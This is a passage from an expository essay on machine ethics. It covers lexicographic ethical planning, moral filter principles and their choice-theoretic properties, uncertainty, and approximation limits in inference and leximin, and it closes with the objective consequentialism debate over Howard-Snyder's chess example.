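*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) compares plans lexicographically by a ranked list of values instead of by a single sum. Deciding whether any plan beats a given one is still PSPACE-complete. The ranking makes verdicts easier to explain, because when one plan beats another, the result always depends on a single value or set of equally ranked values.

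### Leaving actions out

The do-no-harm test is easier because the program only has to check shortened versions of the plan. It still has to consider leaving out combinations of actions. Suppose a nurse gives a patient two drugs, either of which would be fatal. Leaving out one drug would not save the patient, but leaving out both would. A plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ versions, counting the complete plan and the empty one.

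If a plan fails the test, a short proof can name the harm and the actions to leave out, and running the remaining actions checks it. The test is therefore in co-NP. To show that it is among the hardest problems in co-NP, Lindner and colleagues turn satisfiability problems into plans. A slightly simplified version uses the three coins and three conditions from the alarm example. All three coins start as tails, and a harm is already present. The plan turns each coin to heads, then sets off a machine that removes the harm if the coins meet the conditions, and finally brings the harm back. The agent could have avoided the harm by leaving out the final action and the turning of B, which gives heads-tails-heads and meets the conditions. With a longer list of coins and conditions, the harm is still avoidable exactly when some arrangement of the coins satisfies every condition.

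A short plan has few versions to check, whereas the utilitarian test can be hard for a plan with a single step.

Comparing shortened plans also affects what counts as harm. A robot that pulls a drowning man out of a river and then throws him back fails the test, because leaving out the throw would have saved him. Lindner and colleagues contrast this with a principle that Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed in 1994, which accepts a final harm if it was already present at the start. But the test used by Lindner and colleagues allows an agent to cause a harm and heal it later, unless the modeller adds a permanent fact recording the harm.

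### What the modeller decides

The deontological test is fast because the program only checks the list of actions for a negative number. Pushing the man fails because the modeller gave it −1, and it would pass if the modeller had entered 0. Deontology treats acts as good or bad in themselves, so Lindner and colleagues do not require an action's utility to match its effects.

An action's utility is also the same in all circumstances. Pulling the lever would still have a utility of 0 if fifty people stood on the left track. A modeller who thinks an act is wrong only in some situations has to split it into several actions, one for each kind of situation. If enough actions are split this way, the modeller has to fill in the table of rules with a billion entries.

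The choice of variables can also change a verdict. The footbridge model has one variable for the man, who is either on the bridge or dead on the track. A modeller could just as well use one variable for where he is and another for whether he is alive, and have the trolley kill him. Even if he survived, he would still be on the track and stop the trolley, so his death would count as a side effect. If pushing also had a utility of 0, the double-effect test would permit it.

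Condition 5 depends on where the modeller sets zero. Suppose deaths keep their negative utilities but survival counts as 0. Pulling the lever then totals −1 and doing nothing totals −5, so the utilitarian verdict stays the same. But the final sum for pulling the lever is now below zero and the goal of saving the five no longer has positive utility, so pulling the lever fails the double-effect test.

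*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to do some of the modeller's work. The user supplies a planning task and some general principles, such as beneficence and privacy, and the model generates rules from them. The user then edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The system turns the rules and ratings into action costs and shows the resulting plan next to one made without the rules. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the model produced working code 82.2 per cent of the time. Users still have to check both the rules and the code, so they need some knowledge of a planning language, which Zhong and colleagues admit few of the intended users will have.

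### Filters and a burning building

Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), start from a list of plans that the agent can carry out and that reach an acceptable goal. They define a moral principle as a function that takes this list and returns the permitted plans, much as one of Alexander's filtering axioms does. Making the list may require the exponential search that Stenseke's oracle leaves in place, but once the list exists, filtering it is easy. They define five principles:

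- **Utilitarianism** keeps the plans whose final state has the greatest goodness.
- **Hedonism** keeps every plan that leaves things better than they were at the start. (Pleasure plays no special part in it.)
- **No New Harm** rejects a plan that leads to a new harm, unless every plan on the list does.
- **Remove Harm** rejects a plan that leaves an existing harm in place, unless every plan does.
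- **Harm Avoidance** applies both of these rules to all harms, new and old.

In their example, a fire has just started on the top floor of an office building. A robot can evacuate the employees, extinguish the fire, or raise the alarm and call the fire department. Employees get injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows until the fire is out. If the robot can do each act at most once, in any order, it has 15 plans.

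Suppose the robot applies Utilitarianism twice, first with a score for safety and then with a score for welfare, which here means limiting the damage.

| Standards applied | Plans that remain |
|---|---|
| None | all 15 |
| Safety | evacuate |
| | evacuate, call |
| | evacuate, extinguish |
| | evacuate, call, extinguish |
| | evacuate, extinguish, call |
| Safety, then welfare | evacuate, extinguish |
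| | evacuate, extinguish, call |

Safety removes every plan that doesn't start with the evacuation. Welfare then removes the plans that leave the fire burning or include a call before putting it out.

Limarga and colleagues also try a single score that combines safety and welfare. With their weights, four plans tie: the two in the last rows of the table, which evacuate first, and two that extinguish the fire first and then evacuate. If injuries counted for slightly more, the evacuate-first pair would score best, and if they counted for slightly less, the other pair would. With lexical priority, no one has to decide how much structural damage equals one injury.

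Hedonism permits none of the plans, even those that get everyone out unharmed. It compares the final state with the moment the fire was discovered, when nobody was injured, rather than with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

The harm principles give different results when injuries and fire damage count equally. No New Harm permits the five plans that evacuate first, because injuries would be a new harm. Remove Harm permits the five that extinguish first, because the fire is already there. Harm Avoidance permits no plan, because each harm can be avoided on its own but no plan avoids both. The Asimovian test permitted no plan in the trolley model for the same reason.

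Ranking the harms would solve this. If the robot applies Harm Avoidance to injuries first, only the five plans that begin with evacuation remain. In the model, all five leave the fire damage in place, so the damage counts as unavoidable and Harm Avoidance permits all of them. One of the five, however, evacuates everybody and then lets the building burn, which the welfare score would have ruled out. This definition of harm records only whether damage is present, while a score can also reflect how bad it is.

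### Which filters choose consistently

To compare principles more generally, Limarga and colleagues check each of them against fifteen properties. Eight come from ethics and seven from the theory of choice, which studies how a choice should respond when the menu changes. Three of the latter matter most for an ordered set of filters:

- **Consistency Preservation:** if there are any plans on the menu, at least one is permitted.
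- **Chernoff:** a permitted plan stays permitted when other plans leave the menu.
- **Arrow:** if plans leave the menu but at least one permitted plan remains, the permitted plans on the shorter menu are exactly the ones that were permitted before and are still there.

Chernoff's condition allows a forbidden plan to become permitted on a shorter menu. Arrow's condition allows this only if the shorter menu contains none of the previously permitted plans.

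All five principles satisfy Chernoff and Arrow. They also satisfy Consequential Equivalence (plans with the same final state get the same verdict), Iteration (filtering twice gives the same result as filtering once), Cut (removing forbidden plans never makes a permitted plan forbidden) and Sen (if two menus share a permitted plan, any plan permitted on their overlap is permitted on both). The principles differ on the other nine:

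| Property | Requirement | Satisfied by |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal Welfare | no plan on the menu is better than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | any plan at least as good as a permitted one is permitted | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Independence | a permitted plan stays permitted on any other menu that includes it | Hedonism |
| Beneficence | a permitted plan improves on the starting state | Hedonism |
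| Positive Responsibility | only the facts that a plan makes true matter | No New Harm |
| Negative Responsibility | only the facts that a plan leaves true matter | Remove Harm |
| Harmlessness | a plan whose harms are all among those of a permitted plan is permitted | the three harm principles |
| Consistency Preservation | some plan is always permitted | Utilitarianism |
| Aizerman | removing forbidden plans never makes another forbidden plan permitted | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |

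The paper's theorem lists only four properties for Hedonism, but the table adds six more, including Chernoff and Arrow. The table is right because Hedonism compares each plan with a fixed starting state, so the other available plans can't affect its judgment of that plan.

A sequence of filters satisfies all three listed properties if each filter maximises a fixed score. In the burning building, the safety and welfare scores rank all 15 plans by safety, with welfare breaking ties. A plan is permitted if no other plan on the menu ranks above it. Every finite menu has such a plan, so Consistency Preservation holds. Removing other plans cannot place anything above a permitted plan, so Chernoff holds. If a permitted plan remains on the shorter menu, any other plan permitted there ties with it and was therefore also permitted on the full menu, so Arrow holds.

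This argument fails if the test depends on the menu. Suppose a filter rejects every plan with a below-average score, and three plans score 10, 6 and 1. The average is about 5.7, so the plans scoring 10 and 6 pass. Removing the plan that scores 1 raises the average to 8, so the plan scoring 6 now fails, which violates Chernoff. Alexander's original equality procedure has the same fault, but the repaired version compares fixed rankings and satisfies all three properties.

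The harm principles also depend on the menu, because they excuse any harm that every plan shares. They still satisfy Arrow. If every plan on a shorter menu involves some harm, then so does any plan there that was permitted on the longer menu, so the principle must already have excused that harm. The harm principles fail both Consistency Preservation and Aizerman because two harms can conflict. For example, Harm Avoidance permits nothing on the robot's full menu, but without the plans that extinguish first, the fire damage is unavoidable and the principle permits five plans.

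Applying the principle to one harm at a time avoids both problems. A plan then scores 1 if it avoids the harm and 0 if it doesn't, and the filter keeps the plans with the highest available score. Ranking harms is therefore a special case of applying fixed scores in sequence.

None of these properties defines goodness. Limarga and colleagues describe Aggregationism as adding up people's welfare, but their formal version refers only to the goodness of whole plans. One could define goodness by leximin or by Alexander's repaired filters, and "Utilitarianism" would still satisfy the same ten properties. A utilitarian in this sense could therefore choose any of the three roads in the council's first decision.

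### When the results are uncertain

So far every action has had a known result, and Limarga and colleagues leave uncertainty to later work. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) includes uncertainty and also evaluates the same policy under several moral theories. Each theory has a rank, and theories can share a rank if nobody can say which should take priority.

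In their example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will not get more for two hours. He can wait, or take some from his neighbour Carla without her permission. Each death has a utility of −10.

| Policy | Both live | Only Hal dies | Only Carla dies | Both die | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |
| Steal now | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | −5 |

Hal should steal if expected utility ranks above a ban on stealing, and wait if the ban ranks higher. If the two rank equally, the program uses what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, which evaluates the decision in hindsight from every possible outcome. Under a given theory, an outcome is objectionable if another policy could have led to a better one and also had better prospects when the agent decided. For example, a company that funds research with an even chance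 of saving lives has nothing to regret if the research fails, but a company that makes cosmetics instead has missed a known chance to save lives.

For each policy, the program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that are objectionable under each theory, and it chooses the policy with the lowest total. Under the ban, stealing is objectionable whatever happens, so its total is 1. Under expected utility, waiting is objectionable if Hal dies, so its total is 0.84. If these are the only policies, Hal should wait. Even if waiting meant certain death, the two policies would only tie at 1, because the total depends on how probable an objection is and not on how much is at stake.

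Kolker and colleagues tested a more detailed version with 286 combinations of state and time. When Hal's welfare and Carla's ranked equally, the program chose stealing. It still chose stealing after they added the ban at the same rank, though the total rose from 0.109 to 0.237. Theft is no longer certain in this version, since Hal may die or get caught before he finds the insulin. Hal had to wait when Carla's welfare ranked first, because no risk to her was acceptable. When his welfare ranked first, any chance of saving him justified the risk to her. Lexical priority makes small probabilities decisive here, as it did with Alexander's first filter.

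The totals also depend on the menu, so the procedure can violate Arrow. Suppose Hal's welfare and Carla's have equal rank and every result is certain. Policy A is best for Hal and policy B is best for Carla. Each draws one objection, so both are permitted. Now add policy C, which is better for Hal than A but worse for Carla than either A or B. A now draws two objections, one on behalf of each person, while B and C draw one each, so A is no longer permitted. Removing C would make A permitted again, even though B is permitted with or without C.

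Even if every theory prefers plan *b* to plan *a*, a program that combines them may not. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes how adjusting the weight of each theory to the context can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the program to prefer *b* in such cases. Suppose a theory of rights scores *a* at 1 and *b* at 2, while a theory of welfare scores them at 5 and 6. If the context makes the program judge *a* by welfare and *b* by rights, *a* wins by 5 to 2.

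The insulin case took 52 to 77 milliseconds to run on a laptop. But a policy can lead to exponentially many histories, and the program must compare the histories of different policies, so Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially. They recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

A simpler approach is to replace the ranking with fixed weights. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this in 98 simulated dilemmas for testing programs that learn by trial and error. In one, five people die if a robot does nothing, three die if it switches the trolley to another track, and one dies if it pushes a bystander. Each norm gives a score from 0 to 1, and the higher-ranked norm has a weight of 200 against 1 for the lower.

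| Action | Minimise harm | No personal harm | Overall, if personal harm comes first | Overall, if minimising harm comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch tracks | 0.4 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push | 0.8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the order of the norms changes the best action from switching to pushing, as it would under strict lexical priority. But unlike under strict priority, a small risk of violating the higher norm doesn't always decide the choice. If avoiding personal harm comes first, a 0.4 per cent chance of pushing somebody lowers the score by 200 × 0.004, or 0.8 points, and a large enough improvement on the lower norm can make up for it.

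By default, the benchmark estimates each score from 100 test runs, which is too few to measure such a risk reliably. A program with a 0.4 per cent chance of pushing somebody in each run would complete all 100 without pushing anybody about two times in three, and would look perfectly safe. If it pushed somebody once, its estimated risk would be 1 per cent and it would lose 2 points, more than any improvement on the lower norm could make up for.

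## Approximation when time and information are short

Outside toy problems, anyone who uses these methods has to approximate. Alexander calls it indispensable in practice to look only at a small, local group of beings. He also suggests accepting rougher figures when information or time is short, and says that the more information the system has, the more accurate its choice will be.

Considering only a local group mainly reduces the number of forecasts needed. With 1,000 options and a hundred neighbours, the table shrinks from 8 trillion entries to 100,000. Searching among combinations of acts can still be NP-hard, even with only two people.

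### Leaving out distant beings

Leaving out a being does not change which options the repaired filters keep if its total is the same under every option. Such a being adds the same suffering to every option, so the first filter keeps the same options without it. The same reasoning is behind the Union axiom.

For leximin, one counts how many beings reach each level of welfare, as in the lexitarian version. A being at −3 in both outcomes adds 1 to both counts at −3 and at every lower level, so leaving it out doesn't change the difference between the counts at any level. The same is true of each further being left out, so the shortcut is exact however many are omitted.

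The condition applies to the totals after the adjusting axioms have been applied, which makes it easier to meet. The Creation axiom replaces the happiness of new beings with zero, so one can leave out a future person who will be happy under every option, even if some options would make them much happier than others.

The shortcut also works if one option is better locally by a large enough margin. Suppose the combined suffering of the omitted beings varies by at most *D* between options. If one option causes less local suffering than every other by more than *D*, it also causes the least suffering overall. But the decision maker needs to know something about the omitted beings to estimate *D*.

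When remote effects differ by more than that, the shortcut can fail. Suppose a council has to choose between two drains:

| Group | Suffering with the east drain | Suffering with the west drain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 local residents | 1 | 2 |
| 40 farmers downstream | 2 | 0 |
| 50 fishermen on the coast | 0 | 3 |

If the council considers only the residents, it chooses the east drain. If it adds the farmers, the totals are 3 and 2, so it chooses the west drain. Each farmer ends at only −0.05 with the east drain, equivalent to about 18 days in the worst possible state, but together the farmers outweigh the residents. Adding the fishermen changes the totals to 3 and 5, so the council chooses the east drain again. A council that considers 43 people therefore makes a worse choice than one that considers three, so Alexander is wrong that more information always improves accuracy.

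These errors need not cancel out. Under Creation, people who do not yet exist can add suffering to an option but not happiness, so a council that considers only its present residents can understate the suffering in a plan that leads to more births, but never overstate it. In the example of the country that expects a million births, a local view leaves out the one miserable child, who is the system's reason against having any children, so relying on the shortcut there amounts to following a different moral theory.

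### Forecasting by simulation

The decision maker still needs forecasts for the beings who remain. Exact inference in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, but a program can simulate the network. In each run, it works from causes to effects, choosing a result for each event at random according to the probabilities. It repeats this many times and counts how often the harm occurs. About 9,600 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however large the network is.

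*The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) collects results on when such methods are fast. Simulation is fast if the agent has not observed anything yet and can accept an error of fixed size, such as 0.01.

A limit on proportional error is harder to guarantee. An estimate that is always within a factor of two of the truth must be zero exactly when the true probability is zero. Computing it would therefore determine whether the alarm in the coin example can ever sound, which is the satisfiability problem. If there are 50 coins and only one result sets off the alarm, its chance is about one in a million billion. A simulation of 9,600 runs will almost certainly contain no alarm, which is the same result it would give if the alarm were impossible.

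Once the agent has observed something, even estimating a probability to within a fixed error can take too much computation. Suppose a warning light comes on if the alarm sounds or if a certain fault occurs, and the fault is as unlikely as 100 coins all landing heads. A guard sees the light and wants to know the chance that the alarm sounded. If no result of the 50 coins can set off the alarm, the chance is 0. If at least one can, the alarm is at least a million billion times as likely as the fault, so the chance is almost 1. An estimate that was wrong by 0.49 would still distinguish the two cases and so solve the satisfiability problem. Kwisthout credits Dagum and Luby with the 1993 proof that this kind of approximation is NP-hard for any error below 0.5.

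Simulation fails here because the program has to discard every run in which the light stays off, which is nearly all of them. The problem becomes tractable under certain restrictions:

| What the agent wants to know | Acceptable error | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an event, with nothing observed | fixed | none |
| The chance of an event, given an observation | fixed | the observation is not too improbable |
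| The chance of an event, given an observation | proportional | the event is not too improbable, given the observation |
| The chance of an event, given a few observations | proportional | no probability in the network is close to 0 or 1 |

In each case the allowed error must also not be too small. The restrictions on the network concern its probabilities, whereas exact inference becomes tractable when the network has a suitable shape, such as a chain. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) likewise mentions that approximation is tractable without a tree-like shape when the network has no extreme probabilities. But many moral questions concern rare disasters, which the restrictions exclude because the probabilities are so low.

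Finding a good enough explanation can be intractable too. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, replies to cognitive scientists who assume that the brain can approximate what it cannot compute exactly. Finding the most probable set of hypotheses given some observations is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is almost as probable, or even one whose probability reaches a given figure, such as 0.1. Approximate programs often run fast and perform well, but only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. Kwisthout and colleagues therefore want modellers to specify which inputs those are.

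### What a small error can cost

Even a successful simulation leaves some error. If a plan might cause 20 units of suffering, and the program estimates the chance to within 0.01, its estimate of the expected suffering is accurate to within 0.2 units.

Rounding has a similar effect when it speeds up the search. For example, 30 reforms might each move some welfare from Ben to Ana, up to 1,000 units altogether. If the amounts are exact to a millionth of a unit, a program that lists every total it can reach may need 30 billion steps. Rounding to the nearest hundredth reduces this to 3 million. Each amount is then wrong by at most 0.005, and the total for any combination by at most 0.15. The plan that looks best after rounding therefore contains at most 0.3 units more suffering than the best plan.

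Such errors can be costly under lexical priority. Suppose the council minimises suffering and uses total happiness to break ties:

| Plan | Estimated suffering | True suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1,000 |
| Theatre | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2,000 |

The council chooses the library because its estimated suffering is 0.1 lower. The theatre would actually have caused less suffering and produced 1,000 more units of happiness, but an estimation error of 0.2 led the council to reject it.

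Under classical utilitarianism, if every estimated sum is within *e* of the true sum, the chosen option is at most 2*e* worse than the best one, because the estimate can be up to *e* too high for the chosen option and up to *e* too low for the best. Under the council's rule, the same limit applies to suffering, but there is no limit on the loss of happiness.

Someone who puts suffering first can reply that the extra 0.1 units of suffering are the serious loss, since happiness was only a tie-breaker. But if the true suffering were 5.0 under both plans, the only loss would be the 1,000 units of happiness, caused entirely by the error in the estimate. Reducing that error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many simulation runs.

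### Treating small differences as ties

One remedy is to ignore differences in suffering that are too small to trust. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two candidates' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. The rule is especially appealing when information is unreliable, but it can lead in a circle, as it did for the lexitarian planner who ignored unnoticeable differences. Here is an example with a tolerance of 1 unit of suffering:

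| Plan | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 10.8 | 10 |
| R | 11.6 | 20 |

Q beats P and R beats Q on happiness, but P beats R on suffering, because that difference is 1.6.

A program that compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third can end up with any of them, depending on which two it compares first. It chooses R if it starts with P and Q, P if it starts with Q and R, and Q if it starts with P and R.

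Tversky found that some people choose in circles too. He offered students pairs of gambles from a series of five, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He had selected eight of 18 students because their first answers suggested this pattern. Six of the eight chose in circles in the main experiment, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student usually took the larger prize when the gambles were next to each other in the series, but took the better chance 85 per cent of the time when choosing between the first and last gambles. Afterwards the students were almost certain that their preferences had been consistent.

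Planning programs avoid the circle by measuring the tolerance from the best available option. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) consider strict lexical order "too rigid" because it forbids accepting a minimal risk for a large reduction in cost. Their method keeps every action within a set amount, called slack, of the best one, and then applies the next standard. The order and the slack can also vary with the situation. For example, if the driver is tired, a semi-autonomous car can give first priority, with no slack, to roads where it can drive itself. Later papers that use similar definitions include *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025).

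With a slack of 1, the council keeps P and Q, because their suffering is within 1 of the menu's minimum of 10, and then chooses Q for its happiness. If someone withdraws P, the minimum rises to 10.8, which brings R within the slack, and the council chooses R. Withdrawing a plan the council had rejected has changed its choice, which violates both Chernoff's and Arrow's conditions. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) develops Tversky's rule into a general model of how people with limited rationality choose, rather than how they ought to choose.

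An absolute threshold does not have this fault. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a journey. With slack, a traveller accepts any route that takes at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest, whereas with a threshold, the traveller accepts any route that takes at most 30 minutes. All results that meet the threshold count as equally good, so each plan has a fixed score whichever other plans are available. But if the council accepts anything up to 12 units of suffering, it chooses R, and would still choose R over a plan with 19 units of happiness and no suffering.

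If slack is meant only to allow for error, and every estimate is within *e* of the truth, a slack of 2*e* is enough to keep the option with the least suffering on the menu. The other options that remain may involve up to 4*e* more suffering than that one. With an error of 0.2, the slack is 0.4, and the council may choose an option with up to 0.8 units more suffering than necessary.

Any larger slack changes the moral theory. With exact figures and a slack of 1, an option with 0.99 units more suffering than the minimum can be chosen because it adds 0.01 units of happiness, while one with 1.01 units more is rejected however much happiness it adds. Someone who believes in strict priority should therefore reduce the slack as estimates improve.

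Small allowances also add up over many decisions. Wray and colleagues discount later results by a factor *γ* at each step, so giving up *η* at every step loses at most *η* + *γη* + *γ*²*η* + …, which equals *η*/(1 − *γ*). To keep the total loss within 1 unit when *γ* is 0.99, a program can give up only 0.01 at each step. Alexander does not discount the future, so over 1,000 decisions the limit would be 0.001 each. Tercan and Prabhu report that allowances small enough to keep the guarantee are generally too small to be useful. They cite others who found that programs can still be useful in practice if one ignores the limit.

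### Nearly optimal under leximin

Leximin has the same sensitivity, because a small difference for the worst-off person outweighs any difference for everyone else. In *Leximin Approximation*, Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) look for a suitable definition of a nearly optimal outcome. If one allows an error of 10 per cent, a natural proposal is to accept any outcome with at least 90 per cent of each figure in the leximin choice, but this can admit poor outcomes. For example, if the leximin choice is (1, 2, 3), the proposal accepts (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) even though (0.9, 1000, 1000) might also be possible.

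Hartman and colleagues compare the figures in order, from worst-off to best-off. They reject an outcome only if another is substantially better at some position and at least as good at every earlier one. With an error of 10 per cent, "substantially better" means that the lower figure is less than 90 per cent of the higher. If the options are (1, 2, 3), (0.9, 1000, 1000) and (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), the first two count as nearly optimal and the third does not. This ranking cannot contain cycles, because whenever it puts one outcome above another, exact leximin does too.

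The council can compare its three plans the same way, first by suffering, with a tolerance of 1, and then by happiness. P is substantially better than R, but Q is neither substantially better nor substantially worse than either of them, so the council may choose P or Q. If P is withdrawn, R becomes acceptable and Q stays acceptable. This satisfies Chernoff's condition but not Arrow's, and the council still has to choose between two plans.

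Hartman and colleagues also show how to find a nearly optimal outcome by solving a series of problems that each maximise a single quantity. If a program always reaches at least a share *α* of the maximum in each problem, the outcome is nearly optimal with a share of *α*²/(1 − *α* + *α*²). This share is about 0.89 when *α* is 0.9, and it doesn't depend on the number of people.

The guarantee assumes that nobody's total is negative. Adding 100 to every total would remove the negative numbers, but a person at −5 would then be at 95, where an error of 10 per cent is 9.5 units. A fixed error suits Alexander's totals better. If the program is always within *ε* units of the maximum, the result is nearly optimal with the same *ε*, and adding 100 makes no difference. But the guarantee covers only leximin. The repaired filters minimise total suffering first, and an error at that stage changes which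 options leximin compares.

*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) gives a stronger result for lotteries. If a program can quickly find options with at least a share *α* of the greatest sum of utilities, it can also quickly find a lottery that is nearly optimal under leximin, with the same share. In the earlier example of the four reforms, the hard part was finding a combination that moves exactly 9 units from Ben to Ana. An even chance of moving 8 or 10 units avoids that search and gives both an expected total of zero. But one of them will certainly end up at −1, whereas nobody ends up below zero if the council moves exactly 9.

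### Stopping at a good enough option

A decision maker can also stop at the first option that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. In Stenseke's salad bar version, the diner takes every ingredient that tastes good enough by itself. This requires evaluating each ingredient only once, but it ignores how ingredients taste together, so it can combine sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple.

Judging whole plans avoids such clashes. If one plan in a hundred is good enough, a program that tries plans at random needs about 100 tries on average to find one, whether there are thousands of plans or billions. After 299 tries, it has a 95 per cent chance of having succeeded. But if the only good enough plan is the one combination of 30 reforms that prevents all suffering, a random search will take hundreds of millions of tries on average.

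The decision maker also has to set the standard. One method is to compare the expected gain from examining another act with the welfare lost through delay. Suppose the value of each act is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 40, there are many acts, and the delay from examining one reduces welfare by 1 unit. If the best act so far has value *t*, the next one is better with probability (40 − *t*)/80, and when it is better, the average improvement is (40 − *t*)/2. The expected gain is therefore (40 − *t*)²/160, which exceeds the loss of 1 as long as *t* is below about 27.4.

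| Method | Acts examined, on average | Value of the chosen act, on average | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first act above 0 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Take the first act above 27.4 | 6.3 | 33.7 | 27.4 |
| Examine ten acts and take the best | 10 | 32.7 | 22.7 |

This settles how close to the best is close enough, but only if the harm of delay and the value of a better act are on the same scale. Under lexical priority they may not be. For example, if continuing to look for a better act keeps a patient in pain, the delay adds suffering that no amount of happiness for other people can justify.

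### Storing the answer as a rule

If the same situation comes up again, an agent can reuse its earlier answer. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, tested this in an early toy experiment. Their simulated world had ten situations with several possible actions each. Every action had a random whole-number value from −40 to 40, which the agent could discover only by trying the action. They ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each and counted the steps:

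| Algorithm | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | tries every action, then compares all the values and performs the best | the best values |
| First good result | performs the first action it finds with a positive value | satisfactory values, much faster than full search |
| Stored rule | searches fully once, then stores the best action as a rule for that situation | the best values, at about one twentieth of the cost of full search |

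Storing rules saves so much because each situation comes up about 30 times. If every situation came up only once, it would save nothing. The full search compares all the known values every time, even though the answer never changes. With 20 actions per situation, it would check 600 values over 30 decisions. An agent that stores the answer would check 20 values once and then look up the rule 29 times.

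Real situations seldom repeat exactly, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore in a rule. In the simulation, however, the agent always recognises the situation, and each action has one fixed value. If an action's value changed from 35 to −35, none of the three algorithms would correct its stored value. The simulation also leaves out combinations of actions, uncertain results and conflicts between people, which cause much of the difficulty in real decisions.

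The agent also does harm while it learns. About half of the values are negative, so about half of the actions it tries in a full search make things worse. Stenseke and Balkenius consider full search suitable only when no action would be devastating. Alexander's system could hardly learn this way, because a person's lifetime total is known only after they die.

Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that in a real machine, such as a self-driving car, making the moral choice may take very little computation compared with training. They still think the amount of computation ethical theories require might help explain why certain theories appeal to people. They also suggest that an agent could have reason to commit to a strategy because a dilemma is so hard to compute, rather than for moral reasons.

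## Whether a theory fails if nobody can compute its verdicts

Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the available one that will in fact have the best consequences. Classical utilitarianism is a version of it if actual outcomes, rather than predicted ones, determine what is right. Critics have long complained that nobody can know which act this is. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) used an example from chess to try to turn this complaint into a disproof.

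### The chess case

Suppose Frances's career depends on beating Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion. She knows the rules but is no match for him. She is physically able to make any legal move, and at least one series of moves would beat him. Yet most people would say she can't beat Karpov. Howard-Snyder thinks the same is true of producing the best consequences, which is even more complicated than winning at chess.

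Andrić (2016) sets out the argument in steps:

1. According to objective consequentialism, people ought to produce the best consequences in every situation.
2. In some situations, they cannot produce the best consequences.
3. A person ought to do something only if they can do it.
4. So in some situations, it is false that people ought to produce the best consequences.
5. So objective consequentialism is false.

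Premise 2 depends on an account of ability. Howard-Snyder proposes that people can do something only if choosing to do it would make success at least very likely. She grants that the tennis player Pete Sampras can serve aces against most opponents, even though he sometimes fails when he tries. But deciding to beat Karpov would hardly affect Frances's chances.

One might object that if Frances beat Karpov by luck, this would prove that she could beat him. Howard-Snyder disagrees, but she thinks conceding the point would do little for objective consequentialism. People are about as unlikely to keep guessing correctly which acts have the best consequences as Frances is to beat Karpov. If a lucky guess counted as ability, Howard-Snyder would accept that the theory has about a one in a billion chance of being true.

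### Two senses of "can"

Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, doubts premise 2. He compares producing the best consequences to opening a safe without knowing that the combination is 448-961-5237. Anyone can dial those ten digits, which would open the safe. So in one sense a person who doesn't know the combination can open the safe, because they would succeed if they tried to perform the act under the description "dial 448-961-5237", though not under the description "open the safe".

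Andrić finds this sense too broad. He uses the philosopher Eric Wiland's example of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. Anyone who can type could press the right keys in the right order. If that made them able to write the article, ordinary morality would surely require them to write it. It doesn't, so they are unable to write it in the sense that matters for duty.

The generous sense of "can" creates another problem. With 30 keys, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to type a thousand characters, a number with 1,478 digits. Some of those texts would probably do far more good than anything the typist is likely to write. Wiland (2005), in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism*, argues that whatever people do, they could almost certainly have done something with better consequences, so if objective consequentialism is true, they almost never act rightly. A defender could avoid this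 conclusion by using the stricter sense of "can", which excludes those texts, but that sense makes premise 2 true.

The defender could also accept Wiland's conclusion and say that "wrong" only means "less than the best". Most chess moves fall short of perfect play, though some of them are much better than others. But then a nurse doing ordinary work and a poisoner both act wrongly, and only the ranking of their acts distinguishes them.

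In his other reply, which concerns premise 1, Carlson distinguishes between an act that has the property of producing the best consequences and an act of the type "producing the best consequences". Frances ought to make certain moves, perhaps starting with her king's pawn, and those moves have the property. It does not follow that she ought to perform an act of that type, which she may be unable to do.

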